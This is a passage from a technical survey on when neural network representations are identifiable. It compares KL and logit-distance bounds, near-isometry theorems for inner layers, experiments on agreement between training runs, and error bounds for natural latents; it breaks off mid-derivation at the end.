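Diversity requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions, but an image classifier with ten classes may not. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what goes wrong when diversity fails. Three labels have the unembeddings $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which differ only in their second coordinate. The first coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to all three logits, so it has no effect on the predictions.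 Adding a rapid cosine wave to that coordinate therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but the new embeddings are no longer a linear function of the old ones.

### Permuting the labels

Nielsen and colleagues show that even when diversity holds, a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their embeddings are close to linearly related. They average the divergence over inputs, and values in this section are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). They start from a model whose label vectors all have length $\rho$ and whose embeddings each point most nearly towards one label vector. To build the second model, they permute the label vectors and move each embedding with its label vector, keeping the embedding's length and the angle between the two unchanged. As $\rho$ grows, both models become certain of the same label for every input, and the KL divergence between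 them goes to zero. The embeddings don't depend on $\rho$, so if the permutation makes the two models' embeddings nonlinearly related, they remain so as $\rho$ grows.

Models with nearly equal predictions can have very different representations, as in this example with five labels in two dimensions. In the first model, the label vectors point in directions 72 degrees apart, in the order A, B, C, D, E. Every input with label A has the same embedding, a vector of length 1 in the same direction as A's label vector, and likewise for the other labels. The second model is built the same way, except that the order around the circle is A, D, B, E, C. If the five labels are equally common, every coordinate of one embedding is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the other, so a linear regression of one on the other explains none of the variance.

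The two models always agree on the most likely label and its probability, and differ only on the other labels. For an input with label A, the first model ranks B and E above C and D, and the second does the reverse. This disagreement matters less as $\rho$ increases, because all four wrong labels become very unlikely. The last column of the table gives the divergence in a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues that uses the same kind of construction.

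| Length $\rho$ of the label vectors | Probability of the top label (five-label example) | KL divergence (five-label example) | KL divergence (simulation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.8866 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.2230 |
| 9 | 0.996 | 0.040 | 0.0369 |
| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.0067 | 0.0055 |
| 15 | 0.99994 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.99999 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In the simulation, the mean canonical correlation between the two embeddings never exceeded 0.001. This score is the average correlation between the linear combinations of each embedding's coordinates that correlate best with combinations of the other's. Unlike the MCC, it is 1 whenever the embeddings are invertible linear transformations of each other.

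Suppose every training input has a single correct label, so that the cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for the correct $y$. Both models' losses then go to zero as $\rho$ grows, and in the five-label example both are about 0.0005 at $\rho = 12$. Two models can therefore have losses as close to zero as we like and still have unrelated representations. No model in the family reaches zero loss, because that would take infinitely large logits, so there are no optimal models to which the exact theorem could apply. Compactness gives some stability when the parameters are bounded, but it does not help here because the label vectors grow without limit.

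### A distance that counts unlikely labels

KL divergence weights each log-ratio by the label's probability. At $\rho = 12$, for an input with label A, the first model gives label B a probability of 0.00025 and the second gives it about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 13.4, but label B contributes only 0.003 to the divergence after weighting. The proof of the exact theorem shows that the embedding depends on the unweighted log-ratios. A distance that controls the embedding must therefore count differences in log-probability in full, even for very unlikely labels.

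The log-likelihood-variance distance does this. Let $\psi_y(p)$ be the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y_0 \mid x)$. The main term of the distance between $p$ and $p'$ is the largest value over labels $y$ of

$$\operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi_y(p)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi_y(p')}\right],$$

or of the same expression with $y_0$ in place of $y$ in the two numerators, if that is larger. A second term exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. Two more terms compare the values of $\psi$ themselves, with a small weight $\lambda$. They make the distance a true metric, but the bound on representations does not need them. The distance $d_{\mathrm{LLV}}$ is the largest of the four terms. In the five-label example it equals 1 for every $\rho$ in the table, and in the simulation it stayed at 1.32 while the KL divergence fell by almost four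 orders of magnitude.

To compare representations, Nielsen and colleagues take the vector of $M$ log-ratios $L^\top f(x)$ from each model and standardise each component to variance 1. They then compute the singular values of the matrix of covariances between the two vectors. The dissimilarity $d_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ is 1 minus the average singular value. It is 0 if the standardised vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, in which case the embeddings are linearly related. Their main positive result is that

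$$d_{\mathrm{LLV}}(p, p') \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\mathrm{SVD}} \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

and the same bound holds for the unembeddings. The proof first shows that each standardised log-ratio differs between the models by a variance of at most $4\varepsilon^2$. If the two vectors were equal, the average singular value would be 1. Replacing one by the other changes the covariance matrix by at most $2M\varepsilon$, and by a standard inequality (Weyl's) no singular value can change by more than that.

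Since $d_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ never exceeds 1, the bound gives no information unless $\varepsilon < 1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that a tighter, possibly nonlinear bound exists, and one follows from a formula in their own appendix. Two standardised variables with correlation $r$ have a difference with variance $2(1 - r)$. Because this variance is at most $4\varepsilon^2$, each log-ratio has a correlation of at least $1 - 2\varepsilon^2$ with its counterpart in the other model. These correlations are the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, and the average singular value of a matrix is never smaller than the average of its diagonal. Therefore

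$$d_{\mathrm{SVD}} \le 2\varepsilon^2$$

in any number of dimensions. This bound is informative up to $\varepsilon \approx 0.7$. As with the MCC in slightly nonlinear ICA, the score loses only the square of the error.

### How far KL divergence can go

A simpler distance also works. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits:

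$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $u(x)$ lists the logits of all labels, shifted so that they sum to zero. If $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the $M$ directions that they span, the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

$$1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2}{M\mu}.$$

A small logit distance also preserves concepts that a linear classifier can detect from the embedding, such as whether a statement is true. If a linear classifier detects a concept in one model, there is a linear classifier for the same concept in the other model whose error, in KL divergence, is at most proportional to $d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2$.

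This makes it possible to state exactly what KL divergence can guarantee. If both models give every label a probability of at least $\tau$ for every input, with $\tau < 1/3$, then

$$2\,d_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Limiting the model's confidence therefore restores approximate identifiability and gives a rate, but the constant is very large. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, and it reaches that value only if the model always gives every token the same probability. Even then, guaranteeing a logit distance below 1 requires a KL divergence below about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the factor $1/\tau$ is unavoidable up to logarithmic terms. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, does no better.

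### Language models with the same loss and different behaviour

The same weakness affects a language model's behavior as well as its representations. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call a property of a distribution $p$ $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable if some distribution $q$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) \le \varepsilon$ lacks it. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a type of text distribution for which Xie and colleagues had proved that this ability emerges given enough examples. They then change only the predictions that follow prompts with exactly $n$ examples, making the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the first.

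Such prompts have a rigid format, with a separator after every example, so their total probability is at most $c^n$ for some $c < 1$, and the KL divergence is at most about $0.7\,c^n$. With $c = 0.5$ and $n = 20$ examples, the divergence is less than one millionth of a nat, yet the altered distribution gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on every such prompt. It fails only on prompts of that one length, which is less drastic than being unable to learn in context at all.

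Reizinger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the loss does not depend on the property of interest. They trained a small Transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" cannot begin any valid string, so how the model completes it does not affect the loss. The model still completed 43.7 per cent of such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's, averaged over 20 training runs, whereas an untrained model never did. Two other models, which received extra training for or against this behaviour, reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on these prompts. Something other than the loss, such as the architecture or the optimiser, must therefore have favoured equal numbers in the first model. In practice, training applies a selection rule of the kind an approximate theorem needs, but nobody has yet stated that rule.

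### Does real training avoid the bad cases?

The permuted models' KL divergence becomes small only when the models are extremely confident, so they might seem too artificial to matter. In the five-label example, the divergence is still 0.21 when the top label has a probability of 97 per cent, which is large enough for a test to distinguish the models easily. It drops below 0.01 only when that probability exceeds 99.9 per cent.

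Such confidence is common, however. When every input has one correct label and the model can separate the classes, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow. In language modeling, the next token is uncertain, but usually only among a few candidates. Determining $f(x)$ takes $M$ log-ratios, one for each dimension of the representation. If a text has ten plausible continuations, their probabilities fix only nine log-ratios. In the other 991 directions of a 1,000-dimensional representation, a small KL divergence requires little more than that the other tokens remain unlikely.

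A better argument for optimism is that networks are continuous functions and some inputs are ambiguous. An image that looks partly like a truck and partly like a car must have an embedding between the two clusters, and the KL divergence between two models increases if only one of them gives both labels a substantial probability. Real data may therefore determine which labels are neighbours. In the proof by Nielsen and colleagues, some embeddings lie arbitrarily close together in one model and far apart in the other. If neither model maps two different inputs to the same point, at least one of the networks would have to be discontinuous.

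Their experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, supports both sides. They trained the same kind of network several times, using a standard image network (ResNet18) for $f$ and a two-dimensional embedding. The classes formed clusters around a circle, and cars and trucks were consistently neighbours, as the argument from ambiguous images predicts. But some other clusters changed places, so that trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

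This is good evidence that equally accurate models can differ by a permutation, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. The KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.13, larger than in any row of the table above and almost as large as the test loss. Permutations are also unusually harmful in two dimensions, because each cluster has only two neighbours. In nine dimensions, ten label vectors can all be equally far apart, and any permutation of them is then a rotation or reflection, which the exact theorem allows.

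A second experiment suggests that larger networks are less prone to the problem. Nielsen and colleagues drew points in the plane from a Gaussian distribution and labelled them by direction, with each label covering one slice of the circle and the slice opposite. They used 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels and trained 20 networks for each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, again with two-dimensional embeddings. They left out networks with at most 90 per cent accuracy, which with six labels removed four of the narrowest and none of the widest. As width increased, the average and spread of $d_{\mathrm{LLV}}$ fell and the representations became more similar. Leaving out failed runs probably made the narrow networks look more alike than they were, so it cannot easily explain this trend. Roeder and colleagues had also observed that representations get closer to linearly related as models and data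 sets grow.

In their 2026 experiments, Nielsen and colleagues tested the choice of distance more directly using distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's output probabilities. They trained some students to minimise the usual KL divergence and others to minimise the squared logit distance, and averaged the results over five teachers with five students each. The third data set, SUB, consists of artificial images of birds.

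| Data | Label accuracy: KL student | Label accuracy: logit student | Canonical correlation with teacher: KL student | Canonical correlation with teacher: logit student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, 7 labels | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SUB | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the teachers had also learned to encode attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier could identify the attribute 92 per cent of the time from the teacher's embedding, 72 per cent from the logit student's and 6 per cent from the KL student's. Random guessing would be right 3 per cent of the time. Yet the KL student was slightly better than the teacher at naming the bird.

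These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the choice of distance may not be their only cause. On the artificial data and on SUB, the students trained to minimise the logit distance also reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise KL divergence. The KL students could therefore have come closer to optimal, and some of their dissimilarity may reflect slow training rather than the weakness that the theorem describes. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, where matching every logit has the drawback that the student must also copy the teacher's logits for tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, including any that are just noise.

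## How far representations differ between training runs

The theorems on nearly equal predictions cover only a network's last layer, which determines the logits through a linear map. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson and colleagues study earlier layers, which affect the output through a nonlinear function. They prove that two training runs produce nearly the same representation at an inner layer, up to a rigid motion, if both runs reach the optimum and the rest of the network nearly preserves distances between nearby points. The bound is too loose to explain the agreement measured in practice, and two runs can agree without either recovering the true latent variables.

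### Agreement with each other and agreement with the truth

Suppose we train the same network twice on the same data, starting from different random weights. Nelson and colleagues use "statistical identifiability" to mean that the two networks represent each input in the same way, and "structural identifiability" to mean that this representation matches the latents that generated the data.

In this section, $f_\theta$ is the encoder, which maps an input $x$ to the activations of the chosen layer, and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the network. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of allowed transformations. The representation is statistically $\varepsilon$-nearly identifiable up to $\mathcal{H}$ if, for any two weight settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that minimise the expected loss, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

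$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - h(f_{\theta'}(x)) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every $x$, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. It is structurally $\varepsilon$-nearly identifiable if, for every minimiser $\theta$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\lVert h(f_\theta(x)) - u(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $u(x)$ is the vector of true latents behind $x$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the exact versions.

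If every run is within $\delta$ of the truth up to a rigid motion, any two runs are within $2\delta$ of each other, again up to a rigid motion. So if no rigid motion brings two runs closer than $\varepsilon$, at least one of them is $\varepsilon/2$ or more from the truth, even after the best rigid alignment.

Agreement between training runs is much weaker evidence, because the runs can all produce the same wrong result. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. If $y$ is $x^2$ plus noise, and $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, the best straight line is flat. With enough data, every fitted line will be nearly flat, as if $x$ had no effect on $y$.

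### The theorem for inner layers

Theorem 1 assumes that all minimisers of the loss compute the same output $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$. It also assumes that $g_\theta$ is smooth and one-to-one, and that it multiplies distances between nearby points by a factor between $1/(1+L)$ and $1+L$. Finally, the representations must fill a bounded convex region of $D$-dimensional space. Then the layer is statistically $\varepsilon$-nearly identifiable up to rigid motions, with

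$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region, meaning the largest distance between two representations, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions.

The proof uses the map $T = g_{\theta'}^{-1} \circ g_\theta$, which carries the first run's representations to the second's. It is well defined because the two runs have the same outputs. Each of its two parts changes small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so $T$ changes them by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. The same bound holds for large distances because the region is convex, so the straight line between any two representations stays inside it. No distance exceeds $\Delta$, so $T$ changes every distance by at most $(2L+L^2)\Delta$. A theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä then gives a rigid motion within $c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta$ of $T$ at every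 point.

The assumption about outputs is reasonable for masked autoencoders, which are given part of an image and predict the rest. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of all complete images that fit the visible part. This average is unique, so the assumption can hold even when the reconstruction is imperfect.

The argument has a gap for classifiers and language models. Nelson and colleagues take the last layer before the logits as the output, but the theorem of Roeder and colleagues identifies that layer only up to a linear map. This map can stretch distances by any amount, which the proof does not account for. Using the logits themselves, shifted to sum to zero, closes the gap, because models with equal predictions have equal shifted logits. The constant $1+L$ must then also cover the distortion in the final linear layer. The one-to-one condition is also restrictive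 for classifiers, because it excludes any layer that still contains details of the image that don't affect the predicted probabilities.

### How tight the bound is

The factor $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ is 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 for $L = 0.1$. Nelson and colleagues give $c_3 \approx 18.8$, so in three dimensions a distortion of 1 per cent gives an error bound of 2.7 times the diameter of the whole region. This bound guarantees nothing, though it would be useful if $c_D$ were close to 1.

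The square root comes from the general theorem about near-isometries, which are maps that change every distance by at most a fixed amount. *A survey of nearisometries* (Väisälä, 2001) explains that this rate is unavoidable for thin sets. For example, raising each end of the segment from $-1$ to $1$ in the plane by $\sqrt{\eta}$ bends it into a shallow V. This changes distances by at most $\eta$, but no rigid motion brings the V closer to the segment than $\sqrt{\eta}/2$.

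A ball has no spare direction to bend into, and the error is then at most $10D^{3/2}$ times the change in distances. If the representations fill a ball, we can therefore replace the bound in Theorem 1 by

$$\varepsilon = 10\,D^{3/2}\,(2L + L^2)\,\Delta.$$

The rate is now linear in $L$, as in the average-case bound in $\Theta_p$ for nearly isometric mixing. It is also linear for other convex regions, but the constant gets worse as the region gets thinner. The table compares the two bounds in three dimensions, as multiples of the diameter.

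| $L$ | $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ | Theorem 1 | Linear bound for a ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 | 10.9 |

Neither bound is useful for real networks. For a layer with 768 units, $10D^{3/2}$ is more than 200,000. In a transformer, $f_\theta(x)$ has even more dimensions, because later layers combine information from several positions in the text and $f_\theta(x)$ has to include the activations at all of them.

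Any such bound must depend somewhat on dimension. Väisälä describes a construction by Matoušková that applies a slow logarithmic swirl in many separate planes at once. For any $t > 0$, some map of this kind stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1+t$, yet differs from every rigid motion by at least 0.7 somewhere in the unit ball. But for $t = 0.1$, the construction needs about $10^{14}$ dimensions, so a much better bound might still hold for networks of realistic size.

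Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that the condition on $L$ is hard to test. $L$ must cover the worst distortion anywhere in the region, so measurements at sampled points give only a lower bound on it. They cite research suggesting that weight decay, residual connections and similar techniques push a network's stretch factors towards 1.

The training loss alone does not push different runs toward the same representation. For any smooth invertible map $\varphi$, replacing $f_\theta$ by $\varphi \circ f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ by $g_\theta \circ \varphi^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. Any agreement between runs must therefore come from limits on the architecture, regularisation or the way training proceeds.

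### From rotations to single latents, and from runs to the truth

Theorem 2 removes the remaining rotation by whitening the representations and applying ICA with a contrast function. If two runs agree up to an invertible linear map and an error $\varepsilon$, then after this step they agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most

$$K\varepsilon + K'\varepsilon^2.$$

The proof combines a bound on the effect of whitening with the earlier lemma about ICA on slightly perturbed data. It therefore relies on that lemma's curvature assumption and also assumes that all optima of the ICA objective are the same apart from the order and sign of the components.

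The constants can be large because whitening magnifies directions in which the representation hardly varies. If all representations have length at most 1 and the smallest variance in any direction is 0.01, the bound for the whitening step alone multiplies the error by about 1,000.

Theorem 3, the recovery theorem from the section on slightly nonlinear ICA, assumes independent, non-Gaussian sources and perfect reconstruction. Its proof replaces one of the two encoders with the inverse of the true mixing function, so the mixing function must satisfy the same conditions as the decoder.

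Two runs can agree exactly and both be wrong if the mixing function violates these conditions. Suppose the data are points on a flat disc, and the true latents are each point's distance and direction from the centre. If the decoders are exact isometries, every run recovers the same Cartesian coordinates, up to a rigid motion, and each coordinate depends on both distance and direction.

Nelson and colleagues use an image of a white square on a black background to show when near-isometry is plausible. If the square has a fixed size, equal movements change the image by equal amounts, so the mixing function is an isometry after rescaling. If its size can also vary, equal movements no longer change the image equally, because moving a larger square changes more pixels. With suitable units for size, the mixing function stretches all directions equally, but the stretch still grows with the square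 root of the side length. If the side can double, even the best choice of scale leaves $L \approx 0.19$, which makes $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$ about 0.64. Theorem 3 still applies, but it gives no useful bound.

### Experiments

Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders with only two latents on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. All weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation functions could distort distances. These functions multiplied negative inputs by a factor $\alpha$, which limits the constant $1+L$ of the three-layer decoder to $1/\alpha^3$. The researchers trained ten pairs for each of six values of $\alpha$, from 0 (an ordinary ReLU network) to 1 (a linear network), and excluded 11 of the 60 pairs for poor reconstruction. Among the remaining pairs, the difference between the runs, up to a rigid motion, fell towards zero as the measured distortion decreased.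 Training separate autoencoders for each digit gave similar results.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the rate, because the only curves fitted were proportional to $\sqrt{L+L^2}$ plus a constant. It also goes beyond the theorem, because two latents can't reconstruct handwritten digits well and the best imperfect reconstruction isn't guaranteed to be unique. The networks that distorted distances least agreed most closely but reconstructed the images worst.

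They then compared pairs of pretrained models with the same architecture and training data, although one of the two pairs of masked autoencoders had models of different sizes. For each pair, they fitted several kinds of transformation from one representation to the other and measured the average remaining error as a fraction of the diameter.

| Pair | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid motion and scaling | Linear map | ICA on each model |
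| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA achieved between 25 and 59 per cent of the improvement that the best rigid motion gave over simple reordering, even though it was applied to each model separately and used no information about which representations came from the same input.

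The other columns fit the theory less well. For masked autoencoders, Theorem 1 predicts agreement up to a rigid motion, but allowing any linear map removed more than half of the error that remained after fitting a rigid motion. The runs therefore seem to differ by considerable stretching, which a small $L$ would rule out. Part of the gap may be overfitting, since a linear map has about twice as many free parameters as a rigid motion and Nelson and colleagues scored it on the data they used to fit it. For Pythia, exact theory predicts a perfect linear relation, but the linear map did only slightly better than a rigid motion.

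The size of these errors is also hard to judge because the diameter depends only on the two most distant representations, so a single outlier can make every error look small. The Pythia and ResNet comparisons used only the last layer before the logits, whereas the new part of Theorem 1 concerns earlier layers.

Nelson and colleagues tested recovery of true latents on four disentanglement benchmarks, which are sets of images with known factors such as the position of a robot arm. They applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on these images. The main score, modularity, is 1 if each learned latent encodes only one true factor. ICA raised average modularity across the four sets from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods in the main comparison.

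Nelson and colleagues describe this as state-of-the-art disentanglement, but in their appendix QLAE, which restricts each latent to a few discrete values, scores higher, with an average of 0.76. On the only set of real photographs, ICA raised the score just from 0.42 to 0.44. They also used the true factors to choose the training settings, as is usual on this benchmark, so the scores are best cases. The autoencoders had twice as many latents as true factors, and they skipped whitening to avoid magnifying unused latents. Their method works in these tests, but Theorem 3 does not cover the version they used.

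The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells in which researchers had disabled particular genes. Such images also contain batch effects, which are non-biological differences between microscopes, laboratories or sample plates. Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish altered cells from controls on some plates, then tested it on others. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random altered sample above a random control, so random guessing scores 0.5.

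Averaged over the six genes in the study, the score was 0.69 for the original representation, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation reduced the score to 0.70. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so the drop shows that ICA found more useful coordinates. ICA also concentrated the biological signal in fewer coordinates. The best quarter of the coordinates predicted the alteration 39 per cent better than the rest, compared with 33 per cent after whitening alone and 16 per cent in the original representation.

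These results are consistent with separating biology from batch effects, but they don't establish it. Nelson and colleagues did not measure how much information each component contains about the batch, and the true latents are unknown. In addition, most of the improvement in the classifier's score came from whitening.

### Agreement without exact optimisation

Theorem 1 concerns exact minimisers, and near-minimisers can have very different representations even in the last layer. A similar problem arises in inner layers, where the wrinkled surfaces of Nash and Kuiper allow two decoders with $L = 0$ to have almost equal outputs but very different latents. The theorem excludes this case only because the outputs are not exactly equal.

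A stronger assumption fixes the problem. Suppose each decoder nearly preserves the straight-line distance between all pairs of points, not just nearby ones, and the outputs of two runs differ by at most $\eta$ at every input. Then distances between representations differ between the runs by at most

$$(2L + L^2)\Delta + 2(1+L)\eta,$$

and the theorem about near-isometries still applies. But a decoder that nearly preserves all straight-line distances is itself nearly linear, so this version excludes data on strongly curved surfaces.

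Real networks agree more closely than these results suggest. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested inner layers of nine independently trained copies of the small language model Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activations of another worse than a constant guess would. After McCann applied a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, to the second copy's activations, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance, nearly as much as for the copy it was trained on. This is good evidence that the copies differ mainly by a rotation. But explained variance is an average that mostly reflects the directions of greatest variation, so it could miss large differences on rare inputs. Theorem 1 would bound those differences.

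In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) likewise found that rotations align separate training runs nearly as well as general linear maps do, both for image networks and for Pythia-160m. In convolutional image networks, individual units matched better across runs than they did after a random rotation, so these runs share more than Theorem 1 guarantees.

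Kapoor and colleagues also tracked agreement between runs during training. In image networks, nearly all of it appeared within the first pass through the data, long before accuracy levelled off. In Pythia-160m, it peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then stayed level or declined slightly, although predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Reaching the exact optimum therefore can't be what makes the runs agree. They suggest that the shared data and architecture matter more.

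In the image networks, agreement was strongest in the early layers and weakened with depth. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect this, since layers closer to the output have less network after them to distort distances. A similar argument from the input side may explain it. Two runs receive identical images, so if their first few layers nearly preserve distances, those layers should agree even if later layers differ. Kapoor and colleagues found that early layers align well even in untrained networks, because they compute nearly linear functions of the image.

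On 17 sets of altered images, such as stylised versions of photographs, the early layers of the image networks still agreed but the deeper ones diverged. The definition of statistical identifiability allows this because it requires agreement only on inputs from the training distribution.

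## Error bounds for natural latents

The bounds on agreement between training runs depend on how much a network distorts distances, and their constants are very large. Wentworth and Lorell compare two agents without assuming anything about their internals. They measure every error in bits, and the largest constant in their bound is 2. But in many systems no latent meets the bound's conditions with small errors, and without further assumptions, finite data can confirm the redundancy condition but not the mediation condition.

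### The theorem

Alice and Bob assign the same distribution to the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents. Call Bob's latent $\Lambda$ and Alice's $\Lambda'$. Bob's latent has a mediation error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\Lambda, X_1, X_2) \parallel P(\Lambda)\,P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)\bigr) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}.$$

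The left side equals $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that the observables still share once $\Lambda$ is known. Alice's latent has a redundancy error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ if $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$ are both at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. The theorem is that a mediator nearly determines a redundant latent:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

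Wentworth and Lorell prove this with graphs that show how a distribution factorises. If $X$ determines $Y$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits, attaching a copy of $Y$ to $X$ in any such graph increases the graph's error by at most $\varepsilon$. They attach a copy of $\Lambda'$ to each observable, which accounts for the factor of 2.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof from standard facts about mutual information. Write $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so

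$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) = I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda, X_1) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + \varepsilon_1.$$

The pair $(\Lambda', X_2)$ carries at least as much information about $X_1$ as $\Lambda'$ does alone. By the chain rule,

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda, X_2) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_2,$$

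because the last information term cannot exceed $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$. Together, these inequalities give $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. The two agents' models don't specify how their latents are jointly distributed, but the proof works for every joint distribution that agrees with both models.

An example shows that neither the linear rate nor the constants can be improved. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be independent, with $X_1 = (A, C)$ and $X_2 = (B, C)$. Alice's latent is $(A, B, C)$ and Bob's is a constant. Bob's mediation error is $H(C)$, and Alice's redundancy errors are $H(B)$ and $H(A)$. The conditional entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is $H(A) + H(B) + H(C)$ bits, the sum of these three errors.

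### Uniqueness and translation

The theorem requires only that Bob's latent satisfy mediation and Alice's satisfy redundancy. If both latents satisfy both conditions to within these errors, the theorem applies in each direction, so $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda')$ are both at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. Natural latents are therefore approximately unique, up to a relabelling of their values. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent, in the sense that every other mediator nearly determines it and it nearly determines every other redundant latent.

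The argument that Alice needs redundancy for a guarantee covering every latent Bob might use carries over to the approximate case. Suppose $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon$ for every exact mediator $\Lambda$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are themselves exact mediators, the redundancy error is at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, a redundancy error of $\varepsilon/2$ is enough for the guarantee.

This guarantee holds even if Alice's latent does not mediate. For example, it holds for a constant, which is a function of every latent Bob could choose but explains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that Alice's latent mediates too.

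### Two batches of coin flips

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables, and the bias $\Lambda$ mediates between them exactly. Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch, which is 1 if most flips are heads and 0 if most are tails.

The first batch determines this median exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell computed this figure by summing over all possible pairs of head counts. With $\varepsilon_{\text{red}} = 0.058$, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero, so the version of the theorem with separate errors gives a bound of 0.058 bits.

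We can compare these bounds with the true value. Near a bias of one half, the fraction of heads in 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of $s = 0.0158$. If $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, a coin with bias $p$ gives a majority of heads with probability of about $\Phi((p - \tfrac12)/s)$. Averaging the entropy $h$ of this yes-or-no outcome over all biases gives

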